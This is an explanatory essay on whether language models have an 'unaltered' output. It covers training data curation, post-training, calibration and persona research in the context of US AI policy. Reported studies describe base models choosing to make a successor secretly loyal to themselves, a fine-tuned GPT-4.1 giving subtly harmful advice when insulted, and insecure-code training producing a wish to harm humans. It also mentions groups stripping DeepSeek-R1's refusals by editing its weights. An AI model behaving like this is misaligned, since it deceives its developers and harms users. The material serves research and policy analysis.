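# Is there an unaltered model output against which distortion can be measured?

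## What shapes a model's answer, and what could "unaltered" mean?

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build their replies by repeating that step. In December 2025, the White House executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* directed the US Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs". In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy against companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Critics answered that no unaltered output exists. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), described model output as "design choices (or 'steering') all the way down". The advocacy groups Public Knowledge,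 Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the FTC that it had no "unaltered" baseline to send developers back to.

Suppose we ask a base model, meaning a language model pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant, for the capital of Australia. In this invented example, it gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1. The capital is Canberra, but people often say Sydney because it is the better-known city.

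### The stages behind one answer

Before training starts, somebody decides what text the model will learn from. Most companies say little about this, so the best view comes from Olmo 3, a model family for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data, the code and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes sorting web pages into 24 topics and scoring each page for quality with a small classifier. The team took the classifier's examples of good text from a set of Reddit questions with plain-language answers and from three collections of chatbot instructions and conversations, and used ordinary web pages as the bad examples. "Quality" therefore meant something close to "resembles a helpful explanation". The team then dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. An example curve in the paper discards the bottom 40% of the data and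 repeats the top 5% seven times.

The team chose the balance between topics by experiment. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured each one on a set of test tasks, and chose the mixture that a statistical fit predicted would do best on average. For web text, this raised science, mathematics and software far above their natural share. When the team used tests that emphasised coding, mathematics or question answering, the procedure produced mixtures that favoured those skills. Travel pages and encyclopedia articles presumably mention Sydney and Canberra in different proportions, so a decision about topics could easily change the 0.4 without anyone at the company intending it.

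Outsiders can check all this for Olmo 3, which is unusual. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases with downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against 24 criteria for disclosing how a model was pretrained. Fully open releases met 16.07 criteria on average. The 27 releases that offer little beyond the weights met 5.19 on average, and none met the criterion for disclosing how its data was divided among subject areas. The audit did not cover models that companies offer only as a service.

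In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. Over many passages, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is accurate. Suppose passages posing the Australia question continue with Sydney 50% of the time, Canberra 40% and Melbourne 10%. A model that reproduces those shares incurs an average penalty of 0.94 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives Canberra 0.98 and the other two cities 0.01 each is far closer to the truth but incurs a higher average penalty, 2.77.

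Real models pool evidence from many contexts, so they can do better than the tally for a single sentence, but the objective contains no term for truth. Developers choose the objective and how long to train, but nobody chooses the 0.4 directly.

Pretraining does not always end with raw text, either. Ettinger and colleagues followed the main run with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. They included about 6 billion tokens of instructions paired with responses, and about 8 billion more of worked reasoning, to prepare the model for later training as an assistant. The model produced by this stage is still called a "base" model.

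A base model given the Australia question may name a city or carry on with four more quiz questions, since both are plausible continuations. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on a model for Indian languages called Evon, similarly distinguishes fluency in the target languages from being a helpful assistant, and says fine-tuning has to teach the model to follow requests and hold a conversation. This is part of post-training, which covers all later training that changes the weights. Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The model then trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better, followed by reinforcement learning, in which it generates answers and a scoring rule rewards some of them. Olmo 3 followed this order, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same stages for a newer model.

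Many more people influence the model during post-training. Staff write or select the example conversations and design the scoring rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly, so the raters' tastes also shape the model. Accidents can affect the result too. The Evon team discarded one stretch of fine-tuning after a data-splitting error, and the model they released descends from the curriculum they rebuilt. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that post-training rewrites the same weights that encode the model's knowledge, so no neutral core remains underneath.

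The weights are fixed by the time a user types the question, but the company that runs the product, which may not be the one that trained the model, can still shape the model's input. It writes a system prompt, which comes before the user's message and sets the model's role and rules. Its software may also search the web or a document store and add the results to the input. If those results include an encyclopedia page on Canberra, Canberra's probability should rise close to 1 without any change to the weights. Lin cites a test in which this kind of retrieval improved the factual accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6% to 49% relative to the same model without it. Users also shape the input through custom instructions, uploaded files and the wording of the question.

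All of this still yields only probabilities, from which the decoding rule picks a word. If the operator sets the program to take the most probable token, the imaginary base model prints "Sydney" on every run. If the operator lets it draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, it prints "Canberra" in about four runs out of ten. Two people can therefore give the same model the same prompt and get different answers.

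Separate software may then inspect the exchange and block the reply, replace it or send the question elsewhere. Lin describes this in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. People who download the weights avoid those filters, but the model still refuses some questions because of its training. Outside groups have since removed some of these refusals by training the model further or editing its weights.

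Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On some topics, Fable 5 users get a reply from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the safeguards for Mythos 5 only in some areas, so Mythos 5 is not a fully unfiltered version of Fable 5.

### What to compare an answer with

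The critics are right about the engineering, because people's choices shape a model's answer at every stage. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing to the FTC on behalf of 20 states and the District of Columbia, makes the same argument and lists data selection, pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as stages where companies have always shaped outputs.

An answer can still differ from another version's answer, from the facts, from the model's internal representation of the facts, or from what the company led its users to expect. People arguing about "altered" output tend to confuse these differences. Suppose a finished assistant, built on the imaginary base model, prints "Sydney".

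The reply matches the base model's most probable answer, so by that comparison it is unaltered. Whether a reply counts as altered depends entirely on the comparison version, which is the model or configuration it is compared with. If the same assistant prints "Canberra" without its system prompt, then the system prompt has changed the answer, and the same reply counts as altered.

The reply is factually wrong. Accuracy is agreement between an output and the facts, so checking it requires a fact to compare against but no second version of the model. Some questions have no such fact. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century, which no reference book can settle. All three put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT gave the remaining place to Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini gave it to Henry Ford.

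Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation go further. They accept that individual facts in an output may be accurate or inaccurate, but they see no clear way to apply the idea of accuracy to a model's behaviour as a whole. This seems too strong, because the share of questions on a fixed list that a model answers correctly is a definite number, even though someone has to choose the list.

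The comparison with the model's internal representation is the hardest to make. Honesty here means agreement between an output and what the model itself represents as true. Suppose researchers could read from the model's internal activity which city it represents as the capital of Australia. The assistant's reply of "Sydney" would be an honest mistake if the model represents Sydney as the capital, but dishonest if it represents Canberra, even though the output, the base model and the facts are the same in both cases. The base model's 0.5 doesn't distinguish these cases, because it is a prediction of what people write, and a model might represent the right capital internally while predicting the popular error. An accurate answer can also be dishonest, as when a system prompt orders a model that represents Sydney as the capital to say "Canberra". Lin accepts that language models encode rich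 internal representations but denies that they have unified beliefs, so anyone who makes this comparison has to specify what they are measuring inside the model.

What users expect depends on what the company told them. The FTC's proposal, as the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office quotes it, holds that companies have told the public that their products "aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. Because this is a promise about effort, the proposal excuses hallucinations (confident false statements that nobody designed in) as limits of the technology. A company that did its best would not break this promise if its system answered "Sydney". The same answer would break a promise if the company had advertised a fact-checked reference service, and would fulfill one if it had advertised a party game that gives plausible wrong answers. The attorneys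 general add that users may expect companies to correct outputs for bias and to obey anti-discrimination law, which would make some adjustments part of the promise.

### Shift and distortion

Now suppose the assistant prints "Canberra". Its answer differs from the base model's leading answer, and the change made it correct. "Altered" is a poor word for this change because it suggests damage. We can instead call any difference between two versions' answers a *shift*, whether for better or worse. A shift is a *distortion* if a named intervention causes it and it moves answers away from a named standard.

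Detecting a shift requires comparing the probabilities or a large number of replies. Two replies drawn at random from the imaginary base model will differ 58% of the time (1 − 0.5² − 0.4² − 0.1²), even though the model hasn't changed. Two screenshots with different answers are therefore poor evidence that anyone changed anything.

The intervention matters because many errors are not distortions. The base model's 0.5 for Sydney is wrong, but in the example nobody moved it there from an earlier, better version. The standard matters because the same shift can pass by one standard and fail by another. If post-training raises Canberra above 0.4, the shift is a correction when measured against the facts. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that in the strictest technical sense, "accuracy" for a language model means matching the probabilities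 of its training text. The text had Canberra at 0.4, so by that standard the same shift is a distortion. Hardly anyone choosing a chatbot would want that standard, though a linguist studying what people write online might.

Under these definitions, each side in the policy dispute overreaches. The White House order refers to laws that alter "truthful outputs", which presupposes that the output was truthful before the law took effect. In the example, the leading output was false, and a rule requiring "Canberra" would alter it by making it true. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office errs in the opposite direction, concluding that none of the changes companies make to block help with weapons or to comply with the law reduces the models' accuracy. Most may not, but a change made for a good purpose can still eliminate some correct answers, and the only way to find out is to measure the effect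 of that particular change.

Such a measurement requires access to both versions. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE come with public checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every major training stage, so anyone with the hardware can ask each copy the Australia question and see at which stages "Canberra" became more or less likely. Outsiders usually see only the finished replies of a closed product, and Lin notes that in such systems it remains unclear what the weights do and what an external filter does.

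## Is the pretrained model the unaltered version?

The base model is the obvious candidate, because every later version is built from it. Post-training rewards answers that raters like, and raters may like flattery, excessive caution or their own politics. Pretraining has no raters, so nobody has yet rewarded the model for pleasing a user, refusing a request or taking a side. The penalty of −log p is calculated the same way for a socialist pamphlet as for a libertarian blog. Base models may also be better calibrated than the assistants built on them, in that their probabilities more closely match how often they are right.

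*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by three Anthropic researchers, describes an experiment that supports this case well. The model has to continue a text in which a user is about to flip a coin. Heads means the AI gets a harmless probability problem, and tails means it has to write a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the two sides swapped, it kept favouring whichever side led to the kind of task it tends to choose. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%, which is correct for a fair coin.

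If "unaltered" means "before anyone trained it to have preferences", the base model can reasonably be called unaltered. The first problem with this is the text it learned from.

### What goes into the text

Besides filtering for quality, as Olmo 3's team did, developers commonly remove duplicates, which changes the model's probabilities. A press release that 200 websites reprint counts 200 times if duplicates are kept and once if they are removed, and the model gives its text a higher probability when it is counted more often.

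Measuring how much such choices matter requires training the same model several times on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the material about AI. Their blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents as discussing AI or portraying some other non-human intelligence negatively (HAL 9000, for example). They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the flagged documents. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the full corpus, making up about 1% of the total. AI systems behave badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

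The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it dilemmas with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The team had generated the synthetic documents from one set of dilemmas and held back a second set to see whether the effect would carry over to it.

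| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, held-back set |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The models are small, the team had the resources to train each only once, and choosing between two options is very different from acting. The added stories of bad behaviour also made no difference on the held-back set. Still, the team measured all four models before any post-training, and their rates ranged from 9% to 51% on the same questions.

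Even the control model in the first row, which looks like the unaltered one of the four, was trained on data shaped by people's choices. Its main corpus was DCLM, a collection of web text. Tice and colleagues mention, while explaining a drop in test scores, that DCLM's makers had tuned it heavily on standard benchmarks.

The timing of training text also matters. The base model's choices moved further when the team added about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents only near the end of training than when they spread roughly ten times as many over the whole run. Developers also choose late text most deliberately, as in Olmo 3's midtraining.

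Governments can also shape the text without the developer's help. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from the web. They looked for long passages shared with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or that had appeared on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for officially approved content. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the material.

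The team gave Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, extra pretraining on such articles, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Llama 2 had seen little Chinese beforehand, so a model that had seen more might change less. The problem is unlikely to be limited to Chinese, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media in pretraining data across 136 countries and 114 languages.

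A base model's political lean could come from the developer's filtering or from the web text itself. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled four pretraining corpora. About 95% of documents leaned neither left nor right. Among the rest, each corpus had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The lightly curated and heavily curated corpora leaned the same way on all eight policy issues the team examined, though the strength of the lean on some issues varied between corpora. This suggests that curation changes the strength of a lean that was mostly there already.

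Ceron and colleagues also found that the stances in the documents correlated with those of the models trained on them, at 0.88 on average. For the Olmo 3 base model, the correlation was already 0.91 or higher. Eight issues are very few data points, and they note that a correlation doesn't show that changing the text would change the model. The Llama 2 experiment is better evidence on that point.

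Pretraining data also includes text written by chatbots. People have posted chatbot transcripts since ChatGPT came out in 2022, and some developers, like Olmo 3's, deliberately add assistant-style text. Marks and colleagues write that information about earlier chatbots enters pretraining data and appears to influence the characters that current assistants play, though they don't estimate how much of it there is. This weakens the best argument for the base model. Nobody rewarded the new model for refusing, but it has learned to predict refusals that somebody did reward in older models. If a base model in 2026 answers a medical question with a polite disclaimer, the disclaimer may come from another company's RLHF.

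### Popular errors

Even if a developer could get text that nobody had filtered, scripted or generated, it would still include many false statements, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested for errors of this kind with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories, and include whether coughing can stop a heart attack and what happens if you smash a mirror. The models tested were GPT-3 and several others of the period, most of which had no training as assistants. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a person with internet access.

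Surprisingly, the largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

The training penalty explains this. A small model gets things wrong because it has learned its text badly, and scaling up fixes that. GPT-3's failures at multiplication were of this type. But when the training text makes a false answer likely, a model that predicts the text better will give that answer more often. TruthfulQA calls these answers "imitative falsehoods".

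There were two reasons to doubt this account. First, the team had kept 437 of the questions because the largest GPT-3 tended to fail them, so the results might have reflected some quirk of that model. But the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, even though nobody had selected questions against them. And when the team changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as usual. Second, "no comment" counted as truthful, which favours small models that give almost no information. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where uninformative answers weren't an option. The explanation held up reasonably well, although no model beat random guessing by a significant margin on the multiple-choice test.

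The 2021 trend can't be assumed to hold for current base models. The paper's appendix adds results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. They did better than the original group, though still well short of the human. Lin and colleagues had expected changing the training objective to improve results more than increasing model size. Models have improved enormously since then, but the questions and their reference answers have been public for five years, so a high score today may partly reflect training on the answers.

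The reasoning behind it has aged better, because pretraining still rewards a match with the text, popular errors included.

### One model, many characters

TruthfulQA also tested GPT-3 with different introductory texts, one encouraging truthful answers and another encouraging false ones, and found that the model's truthfulness changed significantly. The weights were identical each time, so they can't tell us which score was GPT-3's own.

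A base model continues documents, and what it writes depends on what kind of document the text appears to come from. Post-trained models can behave this way too when a user leaves out the chat formatting. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued as though the sentence came from inside a programming notebook file, and filled in the file's metadata instead of writing a poem. They report that such continuations look very similar to those of base models.

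This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the base model as a reference point. The imaginary base model from earlier assigns Canberra a probability of 0.4, but only for one way of posing the question. The probability might rise to 0.9 if the question appeared in an encyclopedia entry, or fall to 0.1 in a forum thread about embarrassing quiz answers. If the finished assistant assigns Canberra 0.7, whether post-training raised or lowered the probability depends on which document the experimenter chose to write.

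Researchers can average over many wordings, as Ceron and colleagues did. They took 239 political statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and collected 2,160 answers to each, using 72 wordings. Even so, the base models often switched between agreeing and disagreeing, partly because they had trouble following instructions. Pythia-12B had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight policy issues, and the base versions of Olmo 3 and Falcon2 had none on two. The average is still useful, but it reflects the choice of wordings as well as the model.

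Marks and colleagues offer a general explanation, which they call the persona selection model and credit largely to earlier writers. Predicting what people write requires some model of the people, so during pretraining a model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real individuals, fictional villains and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to.

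Some of the evidence comes from odd side effects of training. When researchers fine-tune a model to write insecure code, it may start expressing a wish to harm humans, although nothing in the code mentions harming anyone. According to the persona account, this happens because a character who slips security holes into somebody's program is probably malicious, so training on the code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If this is right, the effect should vanish when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because an obliging character would write it too. Researchers tried this, and the broad change in character did vanish.

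Anthropic also describes recording the internal activity of three open-weight models while they played 275 characters. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. A very similar pattern appeared in base models, where it was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. The underlying paper, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), reports that pushing two base models' activity toward the assistant end made their self-descriptions resemble those of helpful human types. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in the models' activity that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining, and that directions taken from those early checkpoints still steer the finished assistant.

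Marks and colleagues caution that features a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. If so, researchers gathering this second kind of evidence will tend to find the features that fit the theory.

The account also leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour it covers. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, something alien with its own goals uses the Assistant as a mask. The coin test doesn't clearly support either view, because the text broke off in the user's part of the conversation, where the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to other characters, or the model as a whole may have acquired them. It is also unclear how much post-training only draws out abilities the model already had. One cited study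 found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. If companies keep expanding post-training, the finished assistant may owe less and less to the characters learned in pretraining.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different problem. It describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping each other, including 100 in which the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. The paper suggests that this may conflict with the persona selection model, since the stories contained no AI characters. The result does look odd under that model, because the assistant was trained to write the stories, and writing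 about a saboteur doesn't suggest that the writer is one.

But the same paper supports the idea that a model contains many characters. The Assistant picked up habits more readily from characters that resembled it, and in fine-tuned base models, whichever character the prompt called up picked up the habits of similar characters. So "selection" may be the wrong word for what post-training does, but the many characters seem real. Removing post-training therefore brings back all the other characters, rather than revealing what the Assistant would say if it could speak freely.

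### Is there a neutral core?

The psychologist Lin (not the Lin of TruthfulQA) lists the popular idea that a neutral model sits underneath a removable safety filter as one of six misconceptions about language models, and gives two arguments against it.

The first argument, that post-training rewrites the model's weights, works well against people who claim to have restored a model to its original state. The groups that removed political refusals from DeepSeek-R1, for example, produced another modified model that reflects their own choices. But the argument doesn't apply to anyone who has the base checkpoint, such as Olmo 3's.

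Lin's second argument is stronger. Even the genuine base model isn't neutral, because it already reflects the norms, omissions and sampling biases of its pretraining data. Lin doesn't measure this, but the experiments on AI stories and Chinese state media support it.

A great deal of the pretrained model seems to survive post-training, but it includes liars and conspiracy theorists as well as consultants, so it isn't a neutral core. *Tracing Persona Vectors* concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume", but the size and direction of the change vary. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how strongly a persona's attributes affect a model's answers before and after training. Across pairs of models, the average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its level in the base model. In Olmo 3, supervised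 fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, yet it weakened the differences between genders in all three tasks. An outsider therefore can't recover the base model's answers by applying a uniform correction to the assistant's.

A base model's answers can also fail to show the effects of its training data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes mixing text about a desired character into training from the first token. At the end of pretraining, a model trained this way scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the gap on this test emerged after post-training. On a separate test of risky behaviour, the model trained with the extra text did slightly better throughout, by 3.9 points on average. Someone who compared only the two base models on the values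 test would have concluded that the extra text did nothing. Post-training would probably have received all the credit if each base model had been compared only with its own assistant.

### Which comparisons work

A base checkpoint is the right comparison for finding out what changed during post-training. In the coin test, for example, both models received the same 50 texts, so differences in wording can't explain the gap between them. Factual and political questions need more care because the answer can vary with the type of document. To test these fairly, researchers would need to use several types, report the spread, and state whether "base" means before or after midtraining.

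Measuring how the training data affected a model requires training a second base model on different text. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. Training an existing model on additional text, as Waight and colleagues did, takes less computing but only approximates this comparison.

The base model fails as a standard of truth wherever people commonly write something false. It also fails as a standard of neutrality, because its output reflects whatever its training text favoured, including text that a government planted. Even a linguist who wants a record of how people write online would need to know what the developer filtered out.

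A customer also can't use the pretrained model to find out what a chatbot would have said if the company hadn't altered it, because the company had to alter the model to make a chatbot.

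## Are pretrained models more truthful because they are better calibrated?

The strongest technical argument for treating the base model as the unaltered version is based on the calibration of its probabilities. If a base model gives certain answers a probability of 0.7, and about 70% of them are right, then 0.7 seems a fair measure of what the model has learned. Post-training often makes this match worse. On this view, the base model's output is truthful and later training corrupts it.

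There is good evidence that base models are better calibrated, at least when they answer directly. But a calibrated model can be wrong most of the time, and the assistants built on these base models usually get more questions right.

### Measuring calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call a predictor calibrated if a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into M bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

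ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose an invented model answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
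| 0.55 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13. The model is overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin.

The model got 68 answers right, so we can bring its ECE to zero simply by replacing every confidence score with 0.68. The answers stay the same, but the scores no longer help anyone spot the wrong ones. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports ECE but doesn't use it to decide which method is best.

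The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.68 and giving the three bins confidences of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 both produce an ECE of zero. The first has a Brier score of 0.218, while the second has a better score of 0.202 because it separates the safer answers from the riskier ones. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one.

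"Confidence" can also mean several things. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

Log loss, the pretraining penalty of −log p, is also a proper scoring rule. If a model gives a continuation a probability of 0.7 in contexts where it appears 60% of the time, training pushes the probability down.

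This explains why a base model's probabilities for the next token tend to be calibrated. It doesn't obviously explain calibration for whole answers, because "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. To measure calibration for whole answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question in proportion to the model's own probabilities and grouped those that meant the same thing. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Canberra", the confidence is 0.7.

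Nakkiran and colleagues first prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when a certain kind of simple adjustment can't reduce its log loss. For example, if answers in the largest group are right only 60% of the time when that group's share is 70%, lowering the probability of every answer in the group in those cases reduces the loss. They then assume that pretraining already makes easy improvements like this.

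But a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Canberra" less likely in all its phrasings, it has to adjust the first token's probabilities, which requires information about which answer will follow. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't have the right answer. The team proved only weaker versions of the later steps, so the support for them is largely experimental.

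The team ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. On mostly competition-level mathematics, for instance, Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.017 to 0.031, measured with a smoothed version of ECE. When these base models reasoned before answering, or when their post-trained versions answered in any style, the error was at least 0.099.

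Calibration fails with step-by-step reasoning even when nobody has post-trained the model. On grade-school word problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often won by a small margin. If 28 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 22 give various wrong answers, the confidence is only 0.56, even though a majority vote would give the right answer.

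The theory explains this well. Reasoning helps because the model can't produce the final answer immediately, but for the same reason it can't predict that answer in advance. To test this, the team trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, without any reasoning, what each model would eventually answer. The models were well calibrated where the add-ons predicted well. When the models reasoned step by step, both the add-ons' predictions and the models' calibration were poor.

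The same untouched weights can therefore be calibrated or miscalibrated depending on whether the prompt asks for reasoning. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Mapping from Meaning* that paraphrasing a question can change a model's distribution of answers considerably. Sampling answers across several paraphrases made the model's uncertainty a better guide to which answers were wrong.

### Training or chat format?

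The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did. Few companies have published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

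GPT-4's before-and-after comparison couldn't show which part of post-training was responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues got closer by comparing three models from one lineage:

- Mistral-7B, a base model
- a version with supervised fine-tuning
- a version with the same fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better

The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised fine-tuned models were better calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, as pretraining does, whereas DPO rewards the model for favouring preferred answers and isn't a proper scoring rule.

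The model largely kept its calibration after fine-tuning. This is evidence from only one model lineage, but it suggests that calibration comes from the training objective and not from leaving the model unaltered after pretraining.

Another suspect is the chat format. Researchers normally test base models on plain text and assistants inside a template that marks the user's turn and the assistant's turn, so the template itself might cause the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two causes by also testing the post-trained models on plain text. They used six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The averages across the six pairs were:

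| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained model, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained model, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Training accounts for about five-sixths of the increase in ECE, and the chat format accounts for the rest. The increase varied a lot between models. In the chat format, the largest Llama model had an ECE of 0.11 and the smallest Gemma model had 0.42.

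The team also showed each post-trained model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the team measured confidence. Who proposed the answer doesn't affect whether it is right. Moving the answer to the user's turn brought confidence closer to accuracy without any retraining.

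In these results, the base models are less accurate than the assistants but have better Brier scores. Someone deciding which answers to double-check might reasonably prefer the base model's probabilities, but would need access to them, because the confidence levels a base model writes out are much less reliable. For the base version of the largest Gemma model, the ECE was 0.52 when the team asked for a percentage and 0.04 when they read off the probability it gave to an answer being true.

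### Does calibration make a model truthful?

In the table above, the better-calibrated models were wrong more often, which is one reason to doubt that better calibration makes pretrained models more truthful. The smallest Gemma base model had an ECE of 0.06 and answered 49% of the questions correctly, while its assistant version had an ECE of 0.42 in the chat format and answered 58% correctly.

The more basic problem is that the probabilities are calibrated to how often an answer appears in text, rather than how often it is true. The imaginary base model's 0.5 for Sydney is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but if every question were like the Australian one, the answers with a confidence of 0.5 would always be wrong.

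Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their theory assumes that the test answers come from the same distribution as the training text, and they would expect a different result on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. Base models are presumably calibrated on ordinary trivia because people who write about it mostly get it right.

A model can also be well calibrated on a mixed test while giving misconceptions as much probability as correct answers. Suppose it gives its leading answer a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 questions, and that answer is correct on 50 of them and a popular misconception on the other 50. The ECE is zero, but a user who sees "Sydney, 0.5" can't tell whether the answer is correct or a misconception.

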